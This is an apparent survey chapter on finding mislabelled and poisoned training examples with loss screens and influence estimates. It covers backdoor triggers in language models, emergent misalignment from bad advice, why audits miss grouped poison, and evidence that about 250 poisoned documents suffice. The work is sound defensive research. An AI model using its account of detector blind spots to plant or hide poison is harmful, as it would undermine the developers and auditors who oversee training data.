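### Loss, confidence and margin

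Ranking examples by loss requires one forward pass per example and no gradients. Two slightly more elaborate screens are also popular.

Confident learning starts from held-out probabilities and sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for class 7 is the average probability of 7 among the images labelled 7. Suppose this is 0.95 and the threshold for class 1 is 0.60. An image labelled 7 is then suspect if the network gives it a probability of 0.62 for 1, because 0.62 is above the threshold for 1. An image labelled 1 with a probability of 0.90 for 7 is not suspect, because 0.90 is below the threshold for 7. Using separate thresholds partly corrects for a network that is overconfident about some classes.

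Area under the margin is an example's average margin over the epochs of training. The margin after each epoch is the logit of the assigned label minus the highest logit among the other classes. A mislabelled image might have margins of −4, −1 and +2 over three epochs, as the network gradually memorises it. The average is −1, even though the last margin looks normal.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) points out that confident learning, area under the margin and TracIn all need a full training run for each new task. It also describes SimiFeat, which compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. SimiFeat repeats this for many randomly altered copies of the image and flags the label if it loses more than half the votes.

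*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes most such methods as combinations of four parts: a model, a measurement made on it (the probe), a way of getting several versions of the model, and a way of combining the measurements. Loss, margin and self-influence are different probes. TracIn adds up its measurements over many checkpoints, so if it beats the final loss, the reason may be the checkpoints rather than the probe. A fair comparison would use the loss averaged over the same checkpoints.

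Many influence studies don't compare their rankings even with simple scores such as loss. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss but don't test the two against each other. Li and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 rankings with similarity scores and random selection, but not with loss, margin or confident learning. For any method that needs a trusted set, another natural baseline would be to train a classifier on the trusted images alone. An auditor with 5,000 trusted images could then rank the other 45,000 by their loss under that classifier.

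In 2017, Koh and Liang tested a spam filter with 10% of its training labels flipped and found that inspecting emails in order of self-influence uncovered the flipped labels faster than inspecting them in order of training loss. With two classes, self-influence is the squared error multiplied by a leverage term, so the leverage must have made the difference. It probably helped by offsetting some of the shrinkage in the errors of high-leverage examples. Held-out predictions, which confident learning already uses, avoid that shrinkage altogether.

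One result on CIFAR-10 suggests how much the error alone contributes to finding mislabelled examples. Li and colleagues took a similarity score that was close to chance, with an AUPRC of 0.218, and multiplied it by the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. The AUPRC rose to 0.337, nearly as high as GradSim with the logit but still far below the best results for TracIn and LiSSA. The best influence scores may therefore contain information that the error does not, but only a comparison with held-out loss or area under the margin could show whether it is worth the extra computation.

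The evidence from naturally occurring errors is also inconclusive. When Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the unaltered MNIST training images by self-influence, they judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Two of the 16 were labelled 3 but look more like badly drawn eights. This 80% success rate isn't comparable with confident learning's 15% precision on the MNIST test images, because it counts ambiguous digits as successes and covers only the top 20 of 60,000 images.

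The influence ratio has the same problem. With two classes, it ranks examples exactly as the loss does, so it could not have beaten the loss in any of these tests if both used the same predictions. It also removes the leverage term that probably helped self-influence on the spam filter.

### Rare but correct labels

All these screens also flag correct labels to which the network gave a low probability. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why deleting them can be harmful. Many datasets contain many rare types, each with only one or two examples. A network can't infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label. If the test data come from the same source, they will contain other members of these rare types, and the network can label those only by using the example it memorised. The odd labels that will be useful can't be identified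 during training, so a network that does well on rare types will memorise wrong labels too.

The first evidence for this came from Feldman and Zhang's experiments on images, and there is now evidence from text too. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that, on three language tasks, removing the most memorised training examples lowered test performance markedly more than removing the same number at random. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds a theoretical reason, derived for a simple linear model: memorising a rare feature can help a model with new inputs that combine it with other features, even if that combination never appeared in training.

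The influence ratio deals with some unusual examples but not with these. In the next table, the first column of numbers is the leverage term, relative to that of an ordinary seven. The network has two classes, 7 and 1, and has trained on none of the three images:

| Image | Relative leverage | Probability of recorded label | Relative self-influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seven, labelled 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 99 |
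| Foggy seven, labelled 7 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Seven with a bar, labelled 7 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 99 |

Self-influence ranks both correctly labelled images above the mislabelled one. The ratio does not flag the foggy seven, or any other ambiguous image, but it still flags the barred seven because the network assigns a high probability to 1. The ratio corrects for unusual inputs only when the network's probabilities reflect uncertainty about them.

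Earlier checkpoints help with memorised errors but can make this worse. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in one of their tabular datasets by discarding most of its examples. After the first epoch, self-influence picked out every remaining example of that class. They counted this as a success because they were looking for rare events, but for an auditor looking for wrong labels, each of those examples would have been a false alarm.

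George and colleagues describe when the data can show whether a label is wrong. If there are many similar examples and nearly all have the same label, a different label is probably wrong. If there are many and they are evenly split between two labels, neither label should count as an error. If there are only a few and their labels differ, the data alone can't show whether one of the labels is wrong, and any screen is likely to fail without further assumptions.

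The meaning of "mislabelled" is uncertain when the inputs don't fully determine the label. George and colleagues call an example mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given the inputs, is below some threshold. Suppose 1% of patients with certain symptoms have a rare disease. With a threshold of 2%, every correct diagnosis of the disease in these patients would count as an error. George and colleagues accept this because they aim to predict the majority class well, but they warn that the definition may not suit work on fairness to under-represented groups.

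One way to tell a rare example from a mislabelled one is to check how removing it changes the network's performance on trusted examples. Removing the barred seven makes the network worse at other barred sevens, while removing a mislabelled seven makes it better at ordinary ones. This works only if the trusted set contains a barred seven. If one seven in a thousand has a bar, a trusted set with 500 sevens has a 61% chance of containing none.

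For the remaining cases, somebody has to look at the image. Automatic deletion does little harm where plenty of similar examples remain, as George and colleagues note, but in a region with few examples it can remove the only correct ones.

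## Finding poisoned examples

A mislabelled example usually conflicts with similar examples in the training data. Poisoned examples tend to come in groups that teach the same association, because the attacker links the same input feature to the same output many times. A network trained on most of the group can predict the labels of the rest, so any score that measures surprise will be low for all of them.

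### Ten examples that share a trigger

Suppose ten poisoned examples contain a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the training data. A linear model gives the trigger a weight w, which has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The response to each example is w plus noise with variance 1. For simplicity, let all ten responses be 1.

After k such responses, the estimate of w is k/(k + 1) and its variance is 1/(k + 1). To test one poisoned example, the auditor fits the model to the other nine, which gives an estimate of 0.9 with a variance of 0.1. The tenth response misses this prediction by 0.1, and the variance of the miss is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The influence ratio is 0.1²/1.1, or about 0.009.

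To test all ten together, the auditor starts from the prior. The average response misses the prediction of 0 by 1, and the variance of this miss is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1. The ratio is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Good data would produce a ratio at least that large 34% of the time, so the group as a whole isn't surprising either. But the estimate has moved from 0 to 0.91, so the observed influence is 0.83, ten thousand times that of a single example.

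| Poisoned examples | Ratio, one tested | Observed influence, one tested | Ratio, all tested | Observed influence, all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.00008 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Each extra copy makes the others look more ordinary, so observed influence exposes the attack only if the auditor removes nearly the whole group at once. Removing nine of the ten examples lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0.5, for an observed influence of 0.17, about a fifth of the value for removing all ten. Removing any one example moves the estimate by only 0.009, so adding up the ten separate effects gives 0.09 instead of the group's full effect of 0.91.

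The group's ratio is low because the prior allows for a weight of 1. With a prior variance of 0.01, which amounts to assuming that an unfamiliar phrase should hardly affect the response, the group's ratio rises to 9.1. Good data would exceed that only 0.3% of the time, but each example's own ratio would still be only 0.83. A ratio for whole groups could catch some triggers if the auditor had good reason to expect small effects. However, nobody writes down such a prior for a neural network, and the auditor would also have to guess which examples belong together.

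Very small ratios are weak evidence of poisoning in a classifier, because every well-learned example has a ratio near zero, whether or not it is poisoned. In other settings they can be a sign of invented data. For example, ten identical responses would be odd when the noise has a variance of 1.

This is related to the masking that affects classical outlier tests. If nine measurements have an average of 0 and a sample variance of 1, a single bad measurement added at 5 lies 4.7 standard errors from them. With two bad measurements at 5, each lies only 2.3 standard errors from the rest, because the other one shifts the average and inflates the noise estimate. With five, each lies only 1.3 standard errors from the rest.

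The nine good measurements are of the same quantity as the bad ones, so a method that resists outliers can recover it. The two measurements at 5 barely affect the median of all eleven. A trigger is harder to deal with because no clean example contains it, so a resistant method has no good data on the trigger to use. The Ukrainian survey with a ratio of 0.04 had the same problem.

### The low-loss penalty

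Observed influence does distinguish the group of ten, but an auditor of a neural network has only estimates of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) show in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* how badly the standard estimates can fail on a group like this. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, which they labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros did little better than chance on MNIST digits. Networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 images must have been responsible.

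For each of 30 networks, Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the prediction for a new image of a zero. They designed the task to be unrealistically easy, but none of four standard estimators, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked images of frogs highest.

This happened because the networks had learned the zeros too well. The median loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs, and the gradients shrank with it. If a two-class network gives one example's label a probability of 0.9999 and another's a probability of 0.7, the errors that scale their gradients are 0.0001 and 0.3. The second gradient is then 3,000 times as long if both outputs are equally sensitive to the parameters. The second example would score 30 times as high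 even if the first gradient pointed exactly in the query's direction and the second had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It is worst for methods that use only the final network, such as influence functions. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, some from before the network had learned the zeros, and it did better, though still poorly. A version of TracIn that scores each image only at the training steps that used it did worse than one that scores every image at every checkpoint. Within a single epoch, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical images could get very different scores depending on when each was used in training.

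Their remedy is to scale every gradient to unit length before comparing it with the query's. Applied to TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), which is, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{GAS}(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \frac{\nabla L(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \rVert}$$

Scaling raised the AUPRC by up to 25 times, depending on the estimator, and the top five images were then consistently zeros. GAS was by far the best scaled estimator.

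With two classes, the influence ratio keeps only the size of the error from the gradient, while GAS cancels that size and keeps the rest. GAS can therefore find a well-learned example related to the query, but it can't show whether a label is surprising.

Gradient length can also vary greatly between a network's layers. In networks under one kind of attack, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the target gradient's length. A second version, GAS-L, scales each layer's gradient separately.

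Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both versions on four published attacks. Starting from one input that the attack had succeeded on, they removed the training examples with unusually high scores, retrained the network, and repeated this until it classified the input correctly. The table gives the results for GAS, with the number of clean examples worked out from the reported percentages:

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Success before removal | Poison removed | Clean examples removed |
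|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise burst in spoken digits | 30 per digit, with about 3,000 clean recordings | 99.8% | 98.4% | about 2 |
| Faint pattern in photographs | 150 of 10,000 | 90.5% | 87.6% | about 50 |
| Altered film-review sentences | 50 of about 67,400 | 97.9% | 99.6% | about 13 |
| Altered photographs with correct labels | 50 of 25,000 | 77.9% | 65.1% | about 5 |

The procedure runs until the attack fails on the chosen input, so a better test is whether the attack still works on other inputs with the same trigger. The attack's success rate on all such inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for the spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the faint pattern. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The auditor therefore needed one successful attack to start from, and that was enough to find most of the poison.

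### A conditional backdoor in a language model

Some triggers work only in certain contexts, which makes it harder to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Li and colleagues built such an attack by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 of them, the prompt contained a trigger phrase in a context that activated it, and the response gave a wrong answer. Another 500 contained the same type of phrase in a different context and kept the right answer. The remaining 4,000 had no trigger. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new questions with both the trigger and the activating context, and was still about 94% accurate when either was missing.

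An auditor who flagged every example with a trigger phrase would be wrong half the time. Gradient length, which needs no query, did hardly better than chance, with an AUPRC of 0.115 compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. The other estimators measured influence on the model's responses to questions on which the attack works:

| Estimator | Loss on whole response | Loss on explanation | Logit of the answer | Margin of the answer |
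|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

In a poisoned response, only the answer was wrong, so the two losses worked worse as queries than the logit or margin, as in the earlier test with wrong answers. With the logit of the answer as the query, TracIn's top 500 also included only 0.1% of the examples with harmless triggers, compared with 21% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations.

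Removing the top 500 examples in TracIn's ranking and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples cut it to 5.0%, which is close to the model's ordinary error rate. TracIn missed about 80 poisoned examples, but these were too few to keep the attack working, perhaps because the 500 harmless triggers greatly outnumbered them. Using GradSim's best ranking removed only about 110 of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time, so removing a small part of the group had almost no effect, as in the ten-example model.

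TracIn's advantage over GradSim probably comes from its use of earlier checkpoints. GradSim uses only the final model, where the low-loss penalty is most severe. This can't be the whole explanation, because LESS in its usual form also averages over checkpoints and did no better than GradSim.

On the other two models that Li and colleagues tested, TracIn scored 0.855 (Gemma-2-9B) and only 0.464 (Llama-3.1-8B). GradSim scored 0.448 on Llama, and representation similarity scored 0.626. The attack also worked less well on Llama, with a success rate of 49%. A model that has learned an attack less completely should have larger gradients on the poisoned examples, which might be why GradSim scored twice as high on Llama as on Qwen.

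These results depend on including the trigger in the query and measuring support for the attacker's wrong answer. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger but measured support for the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC on Qwen fell from 0.872 to 0.061, below chance. When they measured support for the wrong answer but left out the trigger, it was 0.308. An auditor who knows what answer the attacker wants but not the trigger can thus still get about three times the AUPRC of a random ranking, which is useful but far from enough to remove nearly all the poisoned examples.

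The influence ratio might do better here than in the ten-example model if its predictions came from a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned examples. The poisoned answers are wrong answers to ordinary science questions, so the original Qwen3-8B should give many of them a low probability. In a question with two options, a recorded answer with a probability of 0.05 has a ratio of 19. Li and colleagues compared TracIn with gradient length, representation similarity and random selection, but not with this check, which is much simpler, so we can't tell from their test whether finding these examples requires influence estimates.

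### Poison that works without a trigger

Poisoned examples had unusually high influence in a study of text summarisation. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned nine language models on pairs of documents and summaries. They had altered some summaries to reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact, or introduce a bias about a demographic group. The poisoning used no trigger, and the fine-tuned models misbehaved on ordinary documents.

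To find the altered summaries, they estimated each training pair's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents and ranked the pairs by its absolute value. When 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the top 20% of the ranking contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned pairs, depending on the model and the attack, compared with 20% expected from a random selection of the same size. Roughly two in five pairs in the top 20% were therefore poisoned.

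Thota and Nilizadeh then filtered this pool by content. One classifier compared the sentiment of each summary with that of its document, another looked for toxic language, and others checked facts and descriptions of demographic groups. Between 86% and 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned.

The reported recall is harder to interpret. For reversed sentiment in BART-Large, a summarisation model, the top 20% contained 86% of the poison, but the reported recall after filtering was 93%. Filtering can only discard examples, so the 93% cannot be a share of all the poison. If it is a share of the poison in that top 20%, the overall recall is about 80%.

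It is also unclear how much the influence ranking contributed. The content checks matched the attacks, and the fine-tuning sets had at most 30,000 pairs, few enough to run the classifiers on all of them. An auditor would want to know how well the checks work alone before computing influence estimates.

Even so, poisoned examples appear in the top 20% three or four times as often as chance would predict. This is a real effect, and it seems to conflict with the near-random result for gradient length in Qwen3-8B. Both findings can be right because the attacks differ in two important ways.

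Whether influence can identify poisoned examples depends partly on how the attack relates to the query. Poison without a trigger changes the summaries of ordinary documents, so influence on ordinary validation documents is a relevant measure. A backdoor's examples mainly affect inputs that contain the trigger and leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so measuring influence on clean inputs would mostly miss them.

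The other is whether clean examples conflict with the poison. A summary with the wrong sentiment conflicts with thousands of clean pairs in which the summary matches the document. A model may never fit such a summary well. The summary's loss and gradient then stay large, and the low-loss penalty helps the auditor find it. If the poisoned examples share a trigger, however, the model can easily distinguish them from clean ones and fit them perfectly.

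Suppose each poisoned response in the ten-example model is 3 instead of 1. If no clean example has the feature, each poisoned example still has a ratio of only 0.08. If 90 clean examples share the feature and have responses of 0, that ratio rises to 7.4.

This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it directly, and the two used different estimators, models and tasks. A direct test would use the same estimator on the same dataset, with and without a trigger in the poisoned examples.

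### Bad advice and toxic text

Influence estimates can also rank harmful examples that nobody has hidden. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time when asked questions mostly unrelated to careers.

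To trace this behaviour, they sampled ten answers to each question and had another model rate how well aligned each one was. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. This removes what good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, which would otherwise make almost any training example look relevant.

Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the misalignment rate only from 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made little difference. The ranking was clearly informative, because training on only the most influential tenth of the data gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Removing the most influential examples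 did little because the remaining examples were also bad advice, and a random 5% of the data was enough to produce about the same misalignment rate as all of it.

The group effect therefore extends beyond triggers. If many examples each push a model in the same direction, no small set of them is responsible for the result, so even with a good ranking, an auditor can remove the top-ranked examples without fixing the problem.

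In another test, Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while influence estimates based on EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.917. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's scores, so the influence estimates seem to have captured something about which bad examples affected that rate.

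These rankings depended heavily on the model. The correlation between influence scores from different training runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for advice about careers or education.

Toxic language in a pretraining corpus proved harder to trace. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of web text. They ranked the documents by their average influence on a set of toxic completions, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

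Many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words, which help a model predict any text, toxic or not. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions. The ratings in the work on bad advice used a similar subtraction. They also scored every token separately, since a long document may have only a few toxic sentences. They then trained the model to give a low probability to the tokens they selected, about 2% of the total, rather than deleting them.

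This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training. Part of the gain must come from the penalty, which pushes the model away from the selected text, so the result does not measure how much the ranking improved.

Most of the bad examples in these language-model tests were recognisable from their content. The career advice was visibly bad, and a classifier could detect most toxic text. Influence estimates would be most valuable when the harm isn't visible, because the auditor then can't rely on content to find the bad examples. The closest test above is the attack with correctly labelled photographs, which the attacker alters so slightly that they still look natural. GAS found 65% of the altered photographs, the lowest share for any of the four attacks, but with very few false alarms. The experiments on bad advice can't show whether influence estimates would do as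 well on harmless-looking text, because all of the advice that caused the misalignment was openly wrong.

### Finding the behaviour to ask about

The best results all started from the right query. Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal tests began with an input on which the attack had worked, TracIn needed both the trigger and the attacker's answer, and the study of bad advice used the model's own misaligned answers. The f-INE method also used a query to find the poisoned instructions about Joe Biden. An auditor who has only a dataset and a general suspicion has no such query.

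Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to relax this requirement with target identification, which looks for the attacked input and the poisoned examples together. Most predictions depend a little on many training examples. A prediction that an attacker has changed should depend strongly on a small group. Their method, FIT, works as follows:

1. For each input that might be a target, compute the GAS score of every training example.
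2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect.
3. Record the κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number such as 10.
4. Rank the inputs by this number and investigate the highest first.

If the scores of 10,000 clean examples are roughly normal, the tenth largest is about 3.1 standard deviations above the middle. If an attacker has added 150 examples with scores around 8, the tenth largest is about 8 or higher. Using the tenth largest score instead of the largest prevents a single close match in the training data, such as a near-duplicate of the input, from triggering an alarm. The median and the resistant measure of spread guard against masking.

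FIT ranked the attacked inputs almost perfectly for the spoken digits, the faint pattern and the film reviews. Each test on the correctly labelled photographs had a single target, so its AUPRC was 1 divided by the target's rank. The average AUPRC was above 0.8, which means the target usually ranked first.

The user doesn't need to know which input is the target, but it must be on the list that the method ranks. For a backdoor, at least one input on the list must contain the trigger, which is unlikely in an ordinary test set but possible in the logs of a deployed system after an attack. The method always ranks some input first, even if nobody has poisoned the data, so the ranking alone is not evidence of an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that FIT may miss attacks that use fewer than κ examples. It may also miss attacks whose examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because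 they are then too common to be outliers. Attackers who know how a defence works can also make it less reliable.

Another approach is to find suspicious behaviour in the model's outputs before looking at any training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that affects one task. Such poison could make a model mention Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a short verse. The task is the trigger, so there is no special phrase to find, and a verse that mentions Guatemala looks harmless on its own.

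Their auditor can query both the fine-tuned model and the original, and has a list of 141 candidate tasks. For each task, it compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next word, and it keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. The auditor then samples 90 responses per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that occur in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original's.

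Both steps are necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, and the poisoned task had the largest difference in only 12 of 108 poisoned Llama models, although it was among the top three in 73. Searching all 141 tasks for recurring phrases flagged 21 of 30 clean models, because harmless phrases can also become more common after fine-tuning. With both steps, Sun and colleagues named the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and flagged one of the 30 clean ones. They count an attack as successful if at least 60% of responses on its task contain the planted content. The method named the right task for 45 of the 53 attacks that met this standard.

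An auditor who also has the training data could use the task and the phrase as a query for an influence estimate. If the phrase is always the same, a text search would be quicker. Influence estimates might help more when the planted content varies, as in the attacks where each poisoned response named a member of a category such as Central American countries. Sun and colleagues assumed no access to the training data, so they didn't test this use of influence estimates.

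The auditor's list of candidate tasks again limits what the method can find. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found at least part of the planted content, because those models had started to produce it on other tasks too.

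## The cost of an audit and the decision to inspect

Most of the experiments described so far involved fewer than 100,000 training examples, but a pretraining corpus may hold a billion documents or more. An auditor of a corpus that size has to pay for computing the scores and then for reading the flagged documents.

### Scoring a billion documents

An influence estimate needs at least one gradient per document. Computing that gradient takes about as much work as training on the document once, so scoring a corpus takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training for each checkpoint used.

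Liu and colleagues timed their software library, dattri-LLM, on four H200 graphics processors (GPUs). They used Qwen language models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens in each run. On average, the library was 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. The next table extends its speeds for EK-FAC to a billion sequences:

| Model size (parameters) | Sequences per second | Days on the four GPUs | GPU-hours |
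|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 34 | 3,300 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 138 | 13,200 |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 719 | 69,000 |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 2,067 | 198,000 |

These figures are rough. A large job would spread some fixed costs over more documents, but many documents are longer than 512 tokens.

With the largest model, plain gradient products ran at 6.9 sequences per second, only 23% faster than EK-FAC, which also applies an approximate inverse Hessian. The library keeps the curvature matrices small by projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients down to 64 numbers. Two competing libraries that use full-sized matrices ran out of memory on EK-FAC, one at 7 billion parameters and the other at 14 billion.

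Other set-ups are far slower. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that an EK-FAC job on 5,000 short documents and a 4-billion-parameter model took about 39 hours on one A100, an older GPU. That is 28 seconds per document, almost 600 times the GPU time that Liu and colleagues needed for a larger model. This job handled 200 queries instead of one, kept gradients with 130 million entries and scored every token separately. At that rate, a billion documents would take 7.8 million GPU-hours.

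An auditor who expects further queries will want to store the gradients. One gradient from an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, so a billion would take 16 exabytes. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) reduce this to less than 16 kilobytes per example, or 16 terabytes for a billion. They project each gradient onto a limited set of directions and keep only the sign of each coordinate, plus a scale for each part of the network. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the compressed gradients gave rankings about as good as those of methods that used over 100 times the storage, judged by agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation. They checked against retraining only on the much smaller GPT-2, where their method also beat the other compression methods.

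Compression also speeds up queries. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues found that an earlier method took 211 seconds to score 233,000 text blocks against 1,000 queries, and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Their compressed version took 7 seconds. If the time grew in proportion, a billion blocks would take a little over eight hours, so the slowest step is computing the gradients beforehand.

A developer can avoid a separate pass by saving gradients during training. Liu and colleagues' library saves them without changes to the training code, and they report almost no overhead in a fine-tuning test with a 1-billion-parameter model. If training goes through the corpus once, each document's gradient comes from a model that has not yet been trained on that document. The gradients also come from different states of the model, which makes comparisons with a later query less reliable. Self-influence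 needs no separate query, so it suits this arrangement better.

### The extra cost of expected influence

Estimating expected influence token by token requires an extra backward pass for each draw of replacement tokens, though several draws can share one forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one draw increases the computation for a document's gradients by two-thirds, and 20 draws multiply it by about 14. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, 20 draws would bring the total to about 190,000 GPU-hours.

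The curvature estimate may already supply some of these gradients. As Heo and colleagues note, the Gauss-Newton matrix of a language model averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. An auditor who samples labels to estimate this matrix could save the gradients and reuse them for expected influence. This helps only for the documents used in the curvature estimate, which are usually a small part of the corpus. *Elucidating the Design Space* used recorded labels for its curvature estimates, which would leave no sampled-label gradients to reuse.

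### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to reduce compute is to rank documents by loss and compute gradients only for the top of the list. Loss needs only a forward pass, and training computes it anyway. Keeping the top 1% would cut the 13,200 GPU-hours to 132. However, the later stages can't recover anything the loss screen misses. If many poisoned documents teach the same thing, perhaps only the first few the model trains on will have a high loss.

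Combining the scores differently may also make an estimator that needs little compute good enough. *Elucidating the Design Space* describes a test with 50 invented facts, each taught by 50 documents, mixed with an equal number of distracting documents. Plain gradient products recovered about 1% of the right documents. Averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%. Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, which doesn't shrink the gradients of confidently predicted tokens, raised it to 35%. Both changes together raised it to 100%, without an inverse Hessian. A keyword search also did well, because the queries shared distinctive words with the right documents. It took about six seconds on an ordinary processor for 5,000 documents, but it is useful only to an auditor who already has a query.

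A smaller proxy model can stand in for the one under audit. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the smaller model took 175 times less computation to train. An even smaller model, trained with 370 times less computation than the large one, tracked it poorly on two of six test sets.

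Researchers have used TRAK scores from small image networks to predict how the largest network would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. Using the smaller network therefore lost little accuracy, but the estimates weren't very accurate to begin with. These tests changed large parts of the data, and agreement on individual bad examples may be worse. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of bad advice often differed considerably between models.

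Scoring whole sources, such as websites, gives the auditor fewer units to rank and can reveal a group of documents that each look unremarkable alone. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that broad categories can hide opposing effects, and that adding up document scores doesn't give the group's effect. An attacker can also evade source-level scoring by spreading documents over many sources or placing a few in a very large one.

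Developers can instead build a record of sources into the model. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on them. The training data included each example both in its ordinary form and with a debugging prefix before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. When the prefix was added to new questions, the models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time.

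A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the text, was right about 98% of the time. The five datasets covered different subjects, so a correct tag may show only which dataset the question resembles, not which one caused the answer. DebugLM had an advantage when the answer was a single letter, which gives an outside method very little text to compare. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't add the tags to a finished model, that nobody has tried millions of sources, and that somebody could train a model to give false tags. An auditor with a correct tag would still have to find the bad documents within the source.

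### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few bad documents matter less in a larger corpus. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

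The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success.

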